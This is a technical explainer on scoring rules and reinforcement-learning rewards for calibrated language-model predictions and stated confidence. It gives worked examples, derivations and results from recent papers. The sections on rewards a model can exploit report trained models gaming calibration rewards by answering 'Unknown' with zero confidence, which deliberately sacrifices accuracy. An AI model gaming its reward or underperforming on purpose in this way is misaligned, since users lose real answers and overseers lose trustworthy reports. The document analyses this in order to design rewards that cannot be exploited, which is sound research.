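The floor of −9.21 is the logarithm of 0.0001, so all probabilities below 0.0001 get the same log score. The reward adds 0.75 times the spherical score. For questions about ratings, it also subtracts a ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities and so penalises probability more heavily when it is placed on levels far from the true rating. Without the floor, the sum would be strictly proper. With the floor, Yan and Guo "make no blanket claim that the implemented composite reward is strictly proper".

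The caution is justified because very rare outcomes can cause a problem, although it doesn't arise with the customer's message. There, reporting q has an expected reward of −0.39, against −3.23 for certainty in "refund". But suppose a yes/no question has a true probability of 0.9998 for "yes". An honest report has an expected clipped log score of −0.00190, while reporting 100% has −0.00184. The spherical term is far too small to reverse the order, so the best report is 100% "yes", even though "no" has a nonzero probability.

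A short calculation gives the general cutoff. If an option has a small true probability ε, reporting zero for it lowers the expected clipped score by ε log(ε/0.0001), while giving the freed probability to the other options raises the score by about ε. Reporting ε therefore scores better only if log(ε/0.0001) is greater than about 1, which means ε must be above roughly 0.00027. Below that, the best report gives the option zero probability.

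Clipping also removes the slope below the floor. If the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.00001 and the customer wants a refund, doubling that probability leaves the clipped log term unchanged. The term therefore does nothing to correct a model that is extremely confident and wrong, which is when the unclipped log is most useful. Yan and Guo avoid most of this problem by adding ordinary cross-entropy with equal weight. Its formula has no such floor, so it still pushes the probability of "refund" up.

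One can clip the report instead of the score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) applies the log score to the confidence a language model states, and describes limiting that confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it. Every report from 0.999 to 1 then gets the same score. If the true probability is 0.9998, an honest report ties with a report of 1 instead of losing to it, so the score is still proper but no longer strictly proper.

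Some argue that the effect is minor when the limits are close enough to 0 and 1. That seems right for most decisions. If checking a reply costs $3, the difference between 0.9998 and 1 changes whether to check it only if a wrong automatic reply costs more than $15,000.

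## Rewards on the model's own sampled answers

A strictly proper score compares the whole report with an outcome drawn from q. But in policy gradient training, the model usually draws an answer a from p, and the program scores that answer. A team that knows q can give higher rewards to answers that are more likely under q. The target is then soft, but the best prediction may still be a vertex, which puts all the probability on one answer.

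### Rewarding an answer by its target probability

Suppose the reward for answer a is log q_a. For the customer's message, "refund" earns log 0.6, or −0.51, "fault" earns −1.20 and "invoice" earns −2.30. These numbers stay the same whatever the model predicts, so the expected reward

J(p) = Σ_a p_a log q_a

is linear in p, as it is for the 1/0 reward, and the vertex at the likeliest option maximises it. Predicting q earns −0.898 on average, (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) earns −0.613 and certainty in "refund" earns −0.511.

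The expected log score, Σ_k q_k log p_k, is the expected value of the reward log q_a with p and q swapped. The two are equal when p = q, but moving p from q to (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) lowers the expected log score and raises the expected reward.

The reason becomes visible when each expression is split into an entropy and a divergence:

Σ_k q_k log p_k = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

Σ_a p_a log q_a = −H(p) − KL(p‖q)

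The expected log score includes the entropy of the target, which is fixed, while the expected value of the reward log q_a includes the entropy of the prediction, which a model can lower by becoming more certain. A small move from q towards "refund" lowers the entropy by more than it raises the divergence, so the expected reward increases. The true distribution q is therefore not even a local maximum of the expected reward, unless it gives every option the same probability.

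A calibrated model moves away from q quickly under this reward. With softmax and exact slopes, the first step from p = q changes the three logits in proportion to +0.232, −0.092 and −0.140. The change to the "refund" logit is almost three times as large as under the 1/0 reward.

What matters is whose samples the program scores. If it draws an answer from q, for example by sampling from a teacher model, and raises log p for that answer, training has its optimum at q. If it draws the answer from p and pays log q_a, the optimum is a vertex. Both programs use the same soft target. (In pilot runs with the reward log q_a, Noh and colleagues found that some merged options received several times the probability they should have had.)

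### Subtracting the model's own log-probability

Noh and colleagues correct this by subtracting the log-probability that the model itself gave to the answer:

r = log q_a − log p_a

An answer earns a positive reward if the model gives it too little probability and a negative one if the model gives it too much. The average is

J(p) = Σ_a p_a log(q_a / p_a) = −KL(p‖q)

which is zero at p = q and negative everywhere else, so q is the only optimum.

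At p = (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), a sampled "refund" gets a reward of −0.41, "fault" gets +1.46 and "invoice" gets +1.20. The average update lowers the "refund" logit and raises the other two. When the prediction reaches q, the reward for every answer is exactly zero, so even a single-sample update does not change the model. The log score with sampled labels lacks this property.

However, the program needs a value for q_a, and that value can't be zero. With a one-hot target, every wrong answer the model samples would earn a reward of minus infinity. Noh and colleagues avoid this by first smoothing the label, which spreads 5% of its probability equally over all the options. They then mix the smoothed label, with a weight of 0.3, and the answer of a frozen copy of the original model, with a weight of 0.7.

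When a decision model has only a handful of options, a program can compute the whole sum from p and q, so maximising this J doesn't require sampling. Noh and colleagues point out that the sampled version needs probabilities only for the answers it draws. So it also works when there are too many possible answers to compute the whole sum.

### When the model cannot match every target

KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) have the same minimum if the model can output q exactly. If it can't, the choice between them affects how confident the model becomes.

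KL(q‖p) weights each log ratio by the true probability, so it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen. KL(p‖q) weights each log ratio by the model's probability, so an option with zero probability under the model adds nothing to the sum. For example, if the model gives "invoice" zero probability and predicts (2/3, 1/3, 0), KL(p‖q) is only 0.105, although KL(q‖p) is infinite. KL(p‖q) is large when the model puts probability on an option that is nearly impossible under q.

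*Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the target gives an option at least probability α, and KL(q‖p) is at most D, then the model gives that option more than α exp(−D/α − 1). If the target gives "invoice" a probability of 0.1, a KL(q‖p) of 0.05 guarantees that the model gives it more than 2.2%. KL(p‖q) gives no such guarantee.

The difference matters when a model gives one prediction for inputs that have different targets. In the earlier example, the model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of message, with refund probabilities of 60% and 99%. Under the log score, the best single prediction is the ordinary average, 79.5%. The log-ratio reward averages the logarithms of the targets, so its best prediction is a rescaled geometric mean. The geometric means are √(0.6 × 0.99) = 0.771 for "refund" and √(0.4 × 0.01) = 0.063 for everything else. Rescaling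 them to sum to 1 gives "refund" 92.4%. The model therefore predicts "refund" with 92.4% probability on messages where it is correct 79.5% of the time, even though both targets were correct and training found the optimum.

The same averaging of logarithms means that sampled labels can't replace q. A team without soft targets might smooth each record's label and use that as the target. Under the log score, these labels would average to nearly q. Under the log-ratio reward, if 60% of the records are labeled "refund", 30% "fault" and 10% "invoice", the best prediction is proportional to exp(q_a × L), where L is the logarithm of the ratio between the smoothed label's large and small entries. With 5% smoothing this is (0.70, 0.21, 0.09). With 0.1% smoothing it is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), and as the smoothing approaches zero, the best prediction approaches the vertex. The model's confidence would therefore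 depend on a smoothing constant that the team probably chose only to avoid infinities.

### Correctness minus probability

Often nobody knows q, and the program learns only whether the sampled answer was right. Let c be 1 if it was and 0 if it was not. The reward

r = c − p_a

then pays for being right and charges for the probability that the model gave to its answer. At p = (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), a sampled "refund" earns 0.1 when the customer wants a refund and −0.9 otherwise. Since 60% of these customers want one, the average is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.3, which is q_a − p_a. An answer with too much probability loses on average, and an answer with the right probability breaks even.

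Antunes and colleagues give a short proof that training on this reward follows the Brier score. In their version the outcome is fixed. Averaging over outcomes replaces c with q_a, and the policy gradient becomes

E[ r ∇log p_a ] = Σ_a p_a (q_a − p_a) ∇log p_a

= Σ_a (q_a − p_a) ∇p_a

= −½ ∇ Σ_a (p_a − q_a)²

The second line uses p_a ∇log p_a = ∇p_a, and the third uses the rule for differentiating a square. The sum in the last line is the expected Brier penalty, apart from a constant that depends only on q. The average update is therefore minus half the gradient of the expected Brier penalty. The factor of one half affects only the size of the steps, so the optimum is q.

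Unlike the log-ratio reward, this one works with sampled outcomes, because the average is linear in c. The best prediction is again 79.5% for the two kinds of message that the model can't tell apart.

Like the Brier score, it also has a small slope when the model is nearly certain of a wrong answer. For the model that is 99.9% certain of "fault", the slope on the "refund" logit is about 0.0006, half the Brier score's. The log-ratio reward's slope is not much better, at 0.004. Under both sampled rewards, the slope is multiplied by the probability that the model samples "refund". Subtracting log p_a increases the reward for a rare answer when the model samples it, but not enough to make up for how rarely that happens.

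Antunes and colleagues reserve sampling for cases like the court office, where the program sees only the result of the action taken. If the label is available, the program can differentiate the Brier score directly, which reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. They train their own model this way. *SanSi* does the same with the sum of the Brier and log penalties.

### Differentiating the reward as well

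The derivation above holds the reward fixed while taking the slope, even though r contains p_a. A program does this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a computed number as a constant. It looks like a technicality, and someone might reasonably think it more correct to differentiate everything. In a decision model that is easy to do, because all the probabilities are available and the expected reward is a short sum:

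J(p) = Σ_a p_a (q_a − p_a)

Maximising this sum gives a different answer. At an interior peak, moving a little probability from one option to another must leave J unchanged, so the slope q_a − 2p_a has to be the same for every option. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this gives

p_a = q_a / 2 + 1 / (2K)

for K options. The best prediction lies halfway between q and equal probabilities. For the customer's message it is (0.467, 0.317, 0.217), which is underconfident about "refund" by 13 points and gives "invoice" more than twice its true probability.

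The average reward is zero at q and 0.032 at (0.467, 0.317, 0.217). In a correct run that starts from equal probabilities, the average reward starts at zero, rises, and then returns to zero as the model becomes calibrated. A developer who saves the checkpoint with the highest average reward would therefore keep an underconfident model, even with the stop-gradient in place.

The opposite error is to judge a reward by its average alone. The average of r = 2c − p_a − 1 is exactly the negative of the Brier penalty, but if the update treats the reward as fixed, as policy gradient normally does, training ends at (0.8, 0.2, 0). The 2c term needs a penalty of 2p_a to balance it, and the reward subtracts only p_a. Differentiating p_a would have supplied the other half of the penalty.

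| Reward | Optimum with the reward held fixed | Optimum of the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| log q_a | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| log q_a − log p_a | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| c − p_a | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.467, 0.317, 0.217) |
| 2c − p_a − 1 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |

The log-ratio reward has the same optimum in both columns although it contains p. Differentiating the reward itself adds the average of −∇log p_a, which is

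−Σ_a p_a ∇log p_a = −Σ_a ∇p_a = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. For c − p_a, the added term is −Σ_a p_a ∇p_a, which is zero only in special cases such as equal probabilities.

The log-ratio reward can still give wrong predictions if the code for sampled training omits the stop-gradient on r. Such code usually computes the product r log p_a and lets the software differentiate it. Without the stop-gradient, the software also differentiates r, and log p_a multiplies the resulting extra term, which then no longer averages to zero. If there is also no baseline, the best prediction becomes proportional to the square root of q, or (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). The same omission with c − p_a leads training to about (0.62, 0.38, 0). The log-ratio reward is therefore safe without a stop-gradient when a program differentiates the exact average, but the sampled loss needs one with either reward.

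### eve-rlcd and accounts of how Jev was trained

eve-rlcd, an open decision model by Anthony Maio, uses the reward c − p_a. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, describe its training, which has two stages. Starting from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the first stage raises the log-probability of the correct answer in labelled examples. The second stage uses a separate dataset. The model draws several answers for each input, the program reports whether each one was right, and policy gradient applies the reward.

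The baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other answers to the same input. Because this mean leaves out the answer's own reward, it doesn't shrink the update. No gradient flows through the reward or the baseline, so eve-rlcd has its optimum at q instead of halfway between q and equal probabilities.

If the labels come from q, the objectives of both stages have their optimum at q. Both stages therefore train the model's probabilities towards the same values, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that the first teaches the model to choose correct answers and the second calibrates its probabilities. The second stage replaces the log penalty with the bounded Brier penalty and uses new data. If it improves calibration, the reason must be one of those changes, or that the first stage stopped short of its optimum or overfitted its labels.

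The name refers to Jev, a model TypeSafe announced on September 15, 2026. AI Engineer reports that the company calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, or RLCD. TypeSafe has not published the reward, the loss or the format of the training examples. eve-rlcd is therefore one developer's reconstruction, and its success or failure is weak evidence about Jev.

Among the other reconstructions, the open model Laya adds noise to its logits instead of sampling answers. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* describes Laya's program as scoring the noisy report with a sum of proper scores and adding ordinary cross-entropy to the update with a weight of one. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* samples answers, but its reward applies to a group of them. That reward averages to the negative Brier penalty, with a ranked-probability term for questions about ratings.

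A group reward can have the Brier score as its average without containing p. Suppose the model draws two answers independently. The program adds 1 for each right answer, subtracts 1 if the two answers are the same, and always subtracts another 1. If the true outcome is y, the average reward is 2p_y − Σ_j p_j² − 1, which is the Brier score. On average, the penalty for matching answers has the same effect as the Brier score's penalty for confidence, since a more certain model repeats itself more often. The reward contains no p to differentiate, so the update and the average reward have the same optimum, q.

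Roitman acknowledges that RLCD is proprietary and analyses only what would follow if it used a proper score. He notes that confident predictions receive smaller updates under the Brier score, and reads this as a built-in pull towards calibrated, mid-range probabilities. That reading seems too generous, because smaller updates slow any movement near certainty, including the correction of a model that is confident and wrong. The Brier score pulls predictions towards q because the expected score is best there.

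### Entropy bonuses

Developers often add a bonus for entropy to keep a model trying different answers. With the reward log q_a and a bonus of weight β, the objective is

J(p) = Σ_a p_a log q_a + β H(p)

The reward favours a vertex and the bonus favours equal probabilities, so the optimum lies between them. To find it, write the entropy out as −Σ_a p_a log p_a and collect the logarithms:

J(p) = −β Σ_a p_a log( p_a / q_a^(1/β) )

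If the numbers q_a^(1/β) added up to 1, this would be −β times a KL divergence. Dividing them by their sum makes them a distribution and changes J only by a constant. The divergence is zero at one point alone, so the unique optimum is

p_a = q_a^(1/β) / Σ_k q_k^(1/β)

*The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2023) shows that for any fixed rewards r_a, the best prediction under an entropy bonus is proportional to exp(r_a/β). The result above is the case r_a = log q_a, where the prediction is proportional to q_a^(1/β).

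| β | Best prediction | Error in the probability of "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.473, 0.334, 0.193) | 13 points too low |
| 1 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | none |
| 0.5 | (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) | 18 points too high |
| 0.1 | (0.999, 0.001, 0.00000002) | 40 points too high |

All four predictions are interior points, and only the one for β = 1 is calibrated. At that weight the objective equals the log-ratio reward, because −log p_a averages to the entropy of p. With β = 0.1, a developer looking only at the output would have trouble telling this run from one whose optimum is a vertex.

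The entropy weight that gives calibrated predictions also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling the reward without changing the bonus has the same effect as halving β, so an entropy weight of 1 gives calibrated predictions only when the reward is log q_a itself. Multiplying the log-ratio reward by a constant, however, scales both of its terms and leaves the optimum at q.

Temperature scaling can undo the error here, at least at the exact optimum, because raising q to the power 1/β multiplies all its logits by 1/β.

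That repair fails for the 1/0 reward. An entropy bonus stops the model from becoming certain, since the optimum is also an interior point, proportional to exp(q_a/β), but no β makes it equal to q for the customer's message. The ratio of "refund" to "fault" is correct only when β is about 0.43, and the ratio of "fault" to "invoice" only when β is about 0.18. With β = 0.35, "refund" gets the correct 0.60, but the whole prediction is (0.60, 0.26, 0.14), so the probabilities of the other two answers are wrong.

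### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Many training programs penalise the distance from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. If the reference predicts m, the objective is

J(p) = Σ_a p_a r_a − β KL(p‖m)

and Xiao and colleagues give its optimum as proportional to m_a exp(r_a/β). For the reward log q_a, that is m_a q_a^(1/β).

If the reference gives every option the same probability, the penalty equals an entropy bonus up to a constant, and a weight of 1 gives q. Now suppose that the reference is already perfectly calibrated, so m = q. With the same reward and the same weight, the best prediction becomes proportional to q²:

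(0.36, 0.09, 0.01) / 0.46 = (0.783, 0.196, 0.022)

The calibrated reference leads to an overconfident model because the information in q enters twice, once through the reference and once through the reward. The ignorant reference leads to a calibrated model. With the calibrated reference, a stronger penalty reduces the error, which disappears only as β grows without limit. At β = 10, the best prediction is (0.623, 0.291, 0.087).

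The log-ratio reward doesn't sharpen a calibrated reference. Under the same penalty, its optimum is proportional to (q_a m_a^β)^(1/(1+β)), a weighted geometric mean of the target q and the reference m. If m = q, the optimum is q for any β. A poorly calibrated reference still pulls the optimum away from q. If m is (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) and β is 1, the optimum is (0.786, 0.155, 0.059). Noh and colleagues leave the penalty out of their main method because their target already contains the frozen model's answer.

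If an option has probability zero in the reference, it also has probability zero at the optimum, whatever the reward, because m_a multiplies the whole expression. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a very small m_a has nearly the same effect unless the reward is large enough to outweigh it.

All these optima depend on the reference staying fixed. Some methods instead penalise distance from the model as it was before the latest update, which limits each step but lets the reference move with the model. Qu and colleagues show that standard group-based policy gradient methods behave approximately like this. Each update moves the model towards a soft target over the answers in the group. For example, if 8 of 16 answers are right under a 1/0 reward, and the method subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the target gives the right answers a combined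 probability of 73%.

Repeated steps can push the prediction towards certainty even when the target at each step is soft. Qu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting with exact updates, t steps multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(t r_a/β), before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, and the expected reward approaches its maximum. With the reward log q_a, β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the first step gives exactly q, the second gives q² after rescaling, and after ten steps "refund" has a probability of 99.9%. Qu and colleagues mostly train without a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference, so their objective doesn't counteract this drift.

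## Confidence stated as a number

When a language model writes "I'm 60% sure", it samples that statement like any other text, so two probability simplexes are involved. One contains the model's distribution over the statements it might write, from "0%" to "100%". The other contains the probability given in the statement. For example, "60%" is the point (0.6, 0.4), with 0.6 for the answer being right and 0.4 for it being wrong.

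A model can put nearly all its probability on one statement even when that statement gives the answer a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If it writes "60%" on 99 out of 100 tries, its statements hardly vary, but "60%" still expresses considerable doubt about the answer.

### Always the same statement

Suppose the model has answered "refund" to the customer's message and must now add a confidence x. Let s be the probability that the answer is right, here 0.6, and let c be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the program charges the Brier penalty (x − c)², stating x earns on average

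V(x) = −(x − s)² − s(1 − s)

If the model writes x with probability π_x, its expected reward is

J(π) = Σ_x π_x V(x)

The average reward is linear in π, so it is highest at a vertex, where the model always writes the same statement. Here that statement is "60%", because V is highest at x = s and s = 0.6. Always writing "60%" earns −0.24 on average, against −0.40 for "100%". A model that wrote "100%" on six tries out of ten and "0%" on the others would also state 60% on average, but it would earn −0.48.

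The linear score gives a reward of x for a right answer and 1 − x for a wrong one. Its optimum is also a single statement, "100%". Both rewards remove variety from what the model writes, but only the linear score makes the model overconfident.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, give the exact result. Their model chooses among N + 1 confidence tokens, and token i stands for the probability i/N. The loss, which they call the tokenized Brier score, is

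ℓ(π, c) = Σ_i π_i (c − i/N)²

The expected loss is provably lowest when π puts all its probability on the token whose value is nearest to s. With 101 tokens and s = 0.667, that token is "67". With only ten tokens, 0 to 9, the best token for s = 0.6 is "5", which stands for 0.556, so rounding alone makes the stated confidence about four percentage points too low. If s is exactly halfway between the values of two neighboring tokens, any mixture of the two is optimal.

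ConfTuner applies softmax to the logits of all the confidence tokens and differentiates the probability-weighted sum of their losses, so it doesn't need to sample a confidence. Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, the multi-paragraph question set that Damani and colleagues also used. On other HotpotQA questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 48 to 4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 68 to 10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 63 to 42 for Qwen2.5-7B. All three models were trained with the same loss and the same optimum, so the loss can't explain why Qwen's error stayed so large.

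### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* uses the clipped log score instead. The model generates an answer and then, with that answer fixed, states a confidence from 0 to 10. PPO, a policy-gradient method, trains only the confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues applied this to Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more. Training reduced the ECE from 34.6 to 2.3 points, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

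The confidences also separated right answers from wrong ones better. AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one (ties count half), rose from 0.59 to 0.86. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations did about as well on ECE, at 1.9 points, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.82.

The training transferred unevenly to new subjects. The ECE fell from 45 to 11 points on medical exam questions but rose from 28 to 29 on commonsense questions.

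With so few possible statements, the nearest one doesn't always have the best expected log score. If the program scores "10" as 0.999, "9" is the best statement for an answer with a 96% chance of being right, even though 0.96 is closer to 1 than to 0.9. The log penalty for a wrong answer at 0.999 is so large that "10" becomes the best choice only above about 98%.

### When the model also chooses the answer

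Holding the answer fixed also stops a model from raising its score by giving a worse answer. If the score measures only calibration, a model that can change its answer may do best by giving one that is useless and certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which is perfectly calibrated.

The table shows the expected reward for four replies to the customer's message, each with an honest confidence. "Unknown" is never right.

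| Reply | Brier alone | Log alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund", 60% | −0.24 | −0.67 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| "Fault", 30% | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| "Invoice", 10% | −0.09 | −0.33 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| "Unknown", 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On their own, both calibration scores rank the replies in exactly the wrong order. The scores are higher when the outcome is easier to predict, and the failure of a hopeless answer is as easy to predict as any outcome.

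Damani and colleagues add a reward of 1 for correctness. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

r = c − (x − c)²

When the stated confidence equals the probability s of being right, the expected reward is s − s(1 − s) = s², which rises with s. The best reply is therefore the answer most likely to be right, with its true probability. Adding the same bonus to the log score isn't enough for this message, because "unknown" still earns a higher expected reward than "refund".

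To see what makes the difference, let f(x) be the reward for a right answer with confidence x, and g(x) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model earns W(s) = s f(s) + (1 − s) g(s), which has the slope

W′(s) = f(s) − g(s) + [s f′(s) + (1 − s) g′(s)]

Under a proper score, the bracket is zero because a small change in x gains nothing at the honest report. Only f(s) − g(s) remains, so a better answer receives more reward if being right scores higher than being wrong at every stated confidence.

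Damani and colleagues prove the corresponding condition for a reward made of a fixed bonus for a right answer minus a calibration penalty. The bonus must be at least as large as the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong at the same stated confidence, x. Under the Brier penalty, this extra is (1 − x)² − x² = 1 − 2x, which never exceeds 1. Under the log penalty, it is log((1 − x)/x), which grows without limit as x approaches zero. For example, under the log penalty with a bonus of 1 and a stated confidence of 10%, a right answer receives −1.30 and a wrong one −0.11.

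A larger bonus reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a bonus of 1, giving up is better whenever the best available answer has less than a 65% chance of being right. That threshold falls to about 2% with a bonus of 5.

### How well correctness plus Brier works

RLCR had a 3-point error on HotpotQA, compared with 37 points for correctness-only training, and practice in stating a confidence may explain part of the difference. Damani and colleagues also prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty first, which lowered its error only to 34 points. When they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the first model's answers were right, the error fell to 7 points. Most of the improvement on familiar questions is therefore possible without changing the reward for answers, but it requires running two models.

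On six other question sets, RLCR was again better calibrated than correctness-only training, with an ECE of 21 points compared with 46. The original model had an ECE of 40, so training for correctness alone made calibration worse. The separate classifier had an ECE of 24.

In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the ECE from 26 to 10 points at nearly the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The classifiers also reached an ECE of 10 points. In all these runs, Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that can distort stated probabilities.

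A later comparison found that RLCR lowered accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured an ECE of 40 points and an accuracy of 56.9% after correctness-only training, compared with 22 points and 54.8% after RLCR. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the drop in accuracy was larger, from 59.5% to 52.1%. These results are consistent with the theorem, which shows that the best reply under RLCR is also the most accurate one, but not that a training run of fixed length will find it equally fast.

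Lee and Lee were testing their own method, in which the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward subtracts a penalty for the gap between the two confidences if the answer is right, and for confidence in the reasoning if it is wrong. The combined reward isn't proper. With both penalty weights at 1, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns the highest expected reward at a stated confidence of only 48%. Even so, the method had a lower ECE than RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, 18 points against 22. A likely reason is that the RLCR model was still overconfident at the end of training, so a reward that favors understated confidence brought the confidences closer to the model's actual accuracy.

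### Which rewards a model can exploit

The bonus for being right need not be fixed. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, characterise all smooth pairs f and g that give a model no reason to answer badly or misstate its confidence. Their theorem requires a function w(x), never negative, such that

f′(x) = (1 − x) w(x) and g′(x) = −x w(x)

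and it requires f to be at least as large as g as x approaches zero. The two equations make honest reporting optimal. They also imply f′ − g′ = w, so the advantage of being right can't shrink as the stated confidence rises. That is why checking it near zero is enough. If w is positive everywhere, an honest report is the only optimum and a better answer always earns more.

RLCR, which has w = 2, only just passes the test, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty makes the reward fail, since a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0. Giving up then earns more than trying whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. The plain correctness reward also passes, but only in a weak sense, since w is zero and every stated confidence earns the same.

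Tan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two of the source paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | Giving up pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
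| Correctness + log | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Log or Brier alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The proportional losses were largest on the hard questions, where giving up most often brings a higher reward. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues had also tried rewards that allow this, but did not show that it happened.

Below the thresholds, a model would earn more reward by giving up, but it may not learn to do so in training. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to roughly zero under both exploitable combinations. On the hard problems of another mathematics set, BigMath, the log combination reduced accuracy only from 32% to 27%, although the model's success rate there was far below the 65% threshold. Tan and colleagues leave open when exploitation occurs.

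They also tested a smaller log term, weighted at about 0.19 compared with 1 for the correctness reward, and accuracy did not fall. In theory, a model can still exploit this reward, but only at very low confidences. One safe reward that did reduce accuracy was f(x) = x and g(x) = x + log(1 − x), which satisfies the theorem. Accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was only 33% with this reward, compared with 53% with the correctness-only reward.

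### Rewards that favour erring on one side

Strictly proper rewards differ in how much they penalize missing the best confidence. Tan and colleagues say a reward has an overconfidence bias if it always penalizes a number that is too high less than one that is too low by the same amount. If the reverse holds, the reward has an underconfidence bias.

A sufficient condition for bias depends on the second derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence x, with s fixed. If that derivative rises with x, the reward has an overconfidence bias, because the expected reward curve bends less sharply above its peak than below it. If it falls with x, the bias is towards underconfidence. For correctness plus Brier the derivative is constant, so overstating and understating confidence by the same amount reduce the expected reward equally.

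The reward with f(x) = x and g(x) = x + log(1 − x) penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true probability is 60%, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.077, and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. Under correctness plus Brier, either error lowers it by 0.040.

In the experiments, models trained with rewards from the underconfident end of this range tended to be less overconfident across several datasets and three models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where many badly formatted responses lowered the measured accuracy. These differences can appear only because trained models miss the optimum. A team that expects its model to stay somewhat overconfident might therefore choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence.

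### Averaging over users' caution

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at the RLCR reward another way. They start from users who want an answer only if its chance of being right is at least some threshold t. They first put a random t into each training prompt and rewarded the model for answering or declining accordingly. This failed because the model's refusal rate hardly changed with t.

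They then had the model state a confidence x and let the program apply the threshold. If x is at least t, the answer goes out and earns 1 or −1. Otherwise the program withholds it, for a reward of 2t − 1. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

x(2c − 1) + ∫ₓ¹ (2t − 1) dt = 2cx − x² = c − (x − c)²

which is exactly the RLCR reward. Its equal weighting of correctness and calibration therefore corresponds to treating every degree of caution as equally common.

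If very bold and very cautious users are more common, the same averaging produces a log-type reward. Up to a constant factor, the reward is log(x/ε) for a right answer and log((1 − x)/(1 − ε)) for a wrong one, with x clipped between ε and 1 − ε. Both are zero at x = ε, so this reward passes the test near zero confidence. A log score can therefore be safe if clipping bounds it and the bonus for correctness is large enough.

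Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, measuring calibration with a smoothed version of the ECE. After correctness-only training, the error was 56 points and accuracy was 36%. The RLCR reward gave an error of 18 points and 40% accuracy, and the log-type reward gave 17 points and 36%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model trained with the RLCR reward was right 6% of the time and its confidence was off by 46 points, down from 82 for the original model.

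### Several answers with a probability each

One stated confidence says nothing about how the remaining probability is divided. "Refund, 60%" leaves 40% for everything else, and a developer who wants the whole of q needs more numbers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is

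r = Σ_i c_i − (1/K) Σ_i (x_i − c_i)²

where c_i is 1 if answer i is right. Each right answer earns 1, while its confidence can cost at most 1/K, so replacing a plausible answer with a hopeless one never pays. For the customer's message with K = 3, the best response lists "refund" at 0.6, "fault" at 0.3 and "invoice" at 0.1. The optimum is still a single fixed text, but the text spells out q.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three tasks: medical diagnosis from a short description (DDXPlus), HotpotQA with relevant paragraphs missing, and short programming problems (MBPP). The table compares single-answer RLCR with the three-answer version, judged on the first answer the model lists.

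| Task | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, three answers | ECE, one answer | ECE, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 55% | 43% | 2 points | 1 point |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 19% | 13 points | 31 points |
| Programming | 27% | 48% | 53 points | 37 points |

On the diagnosis task, the first answer became less accurate, but the set of three answers covered more of the correct diagnoses than three separate samples from the single-answer model (0.77 against 0.65 on the coverage measure). The set also took 510 tokens instead of 1,378.

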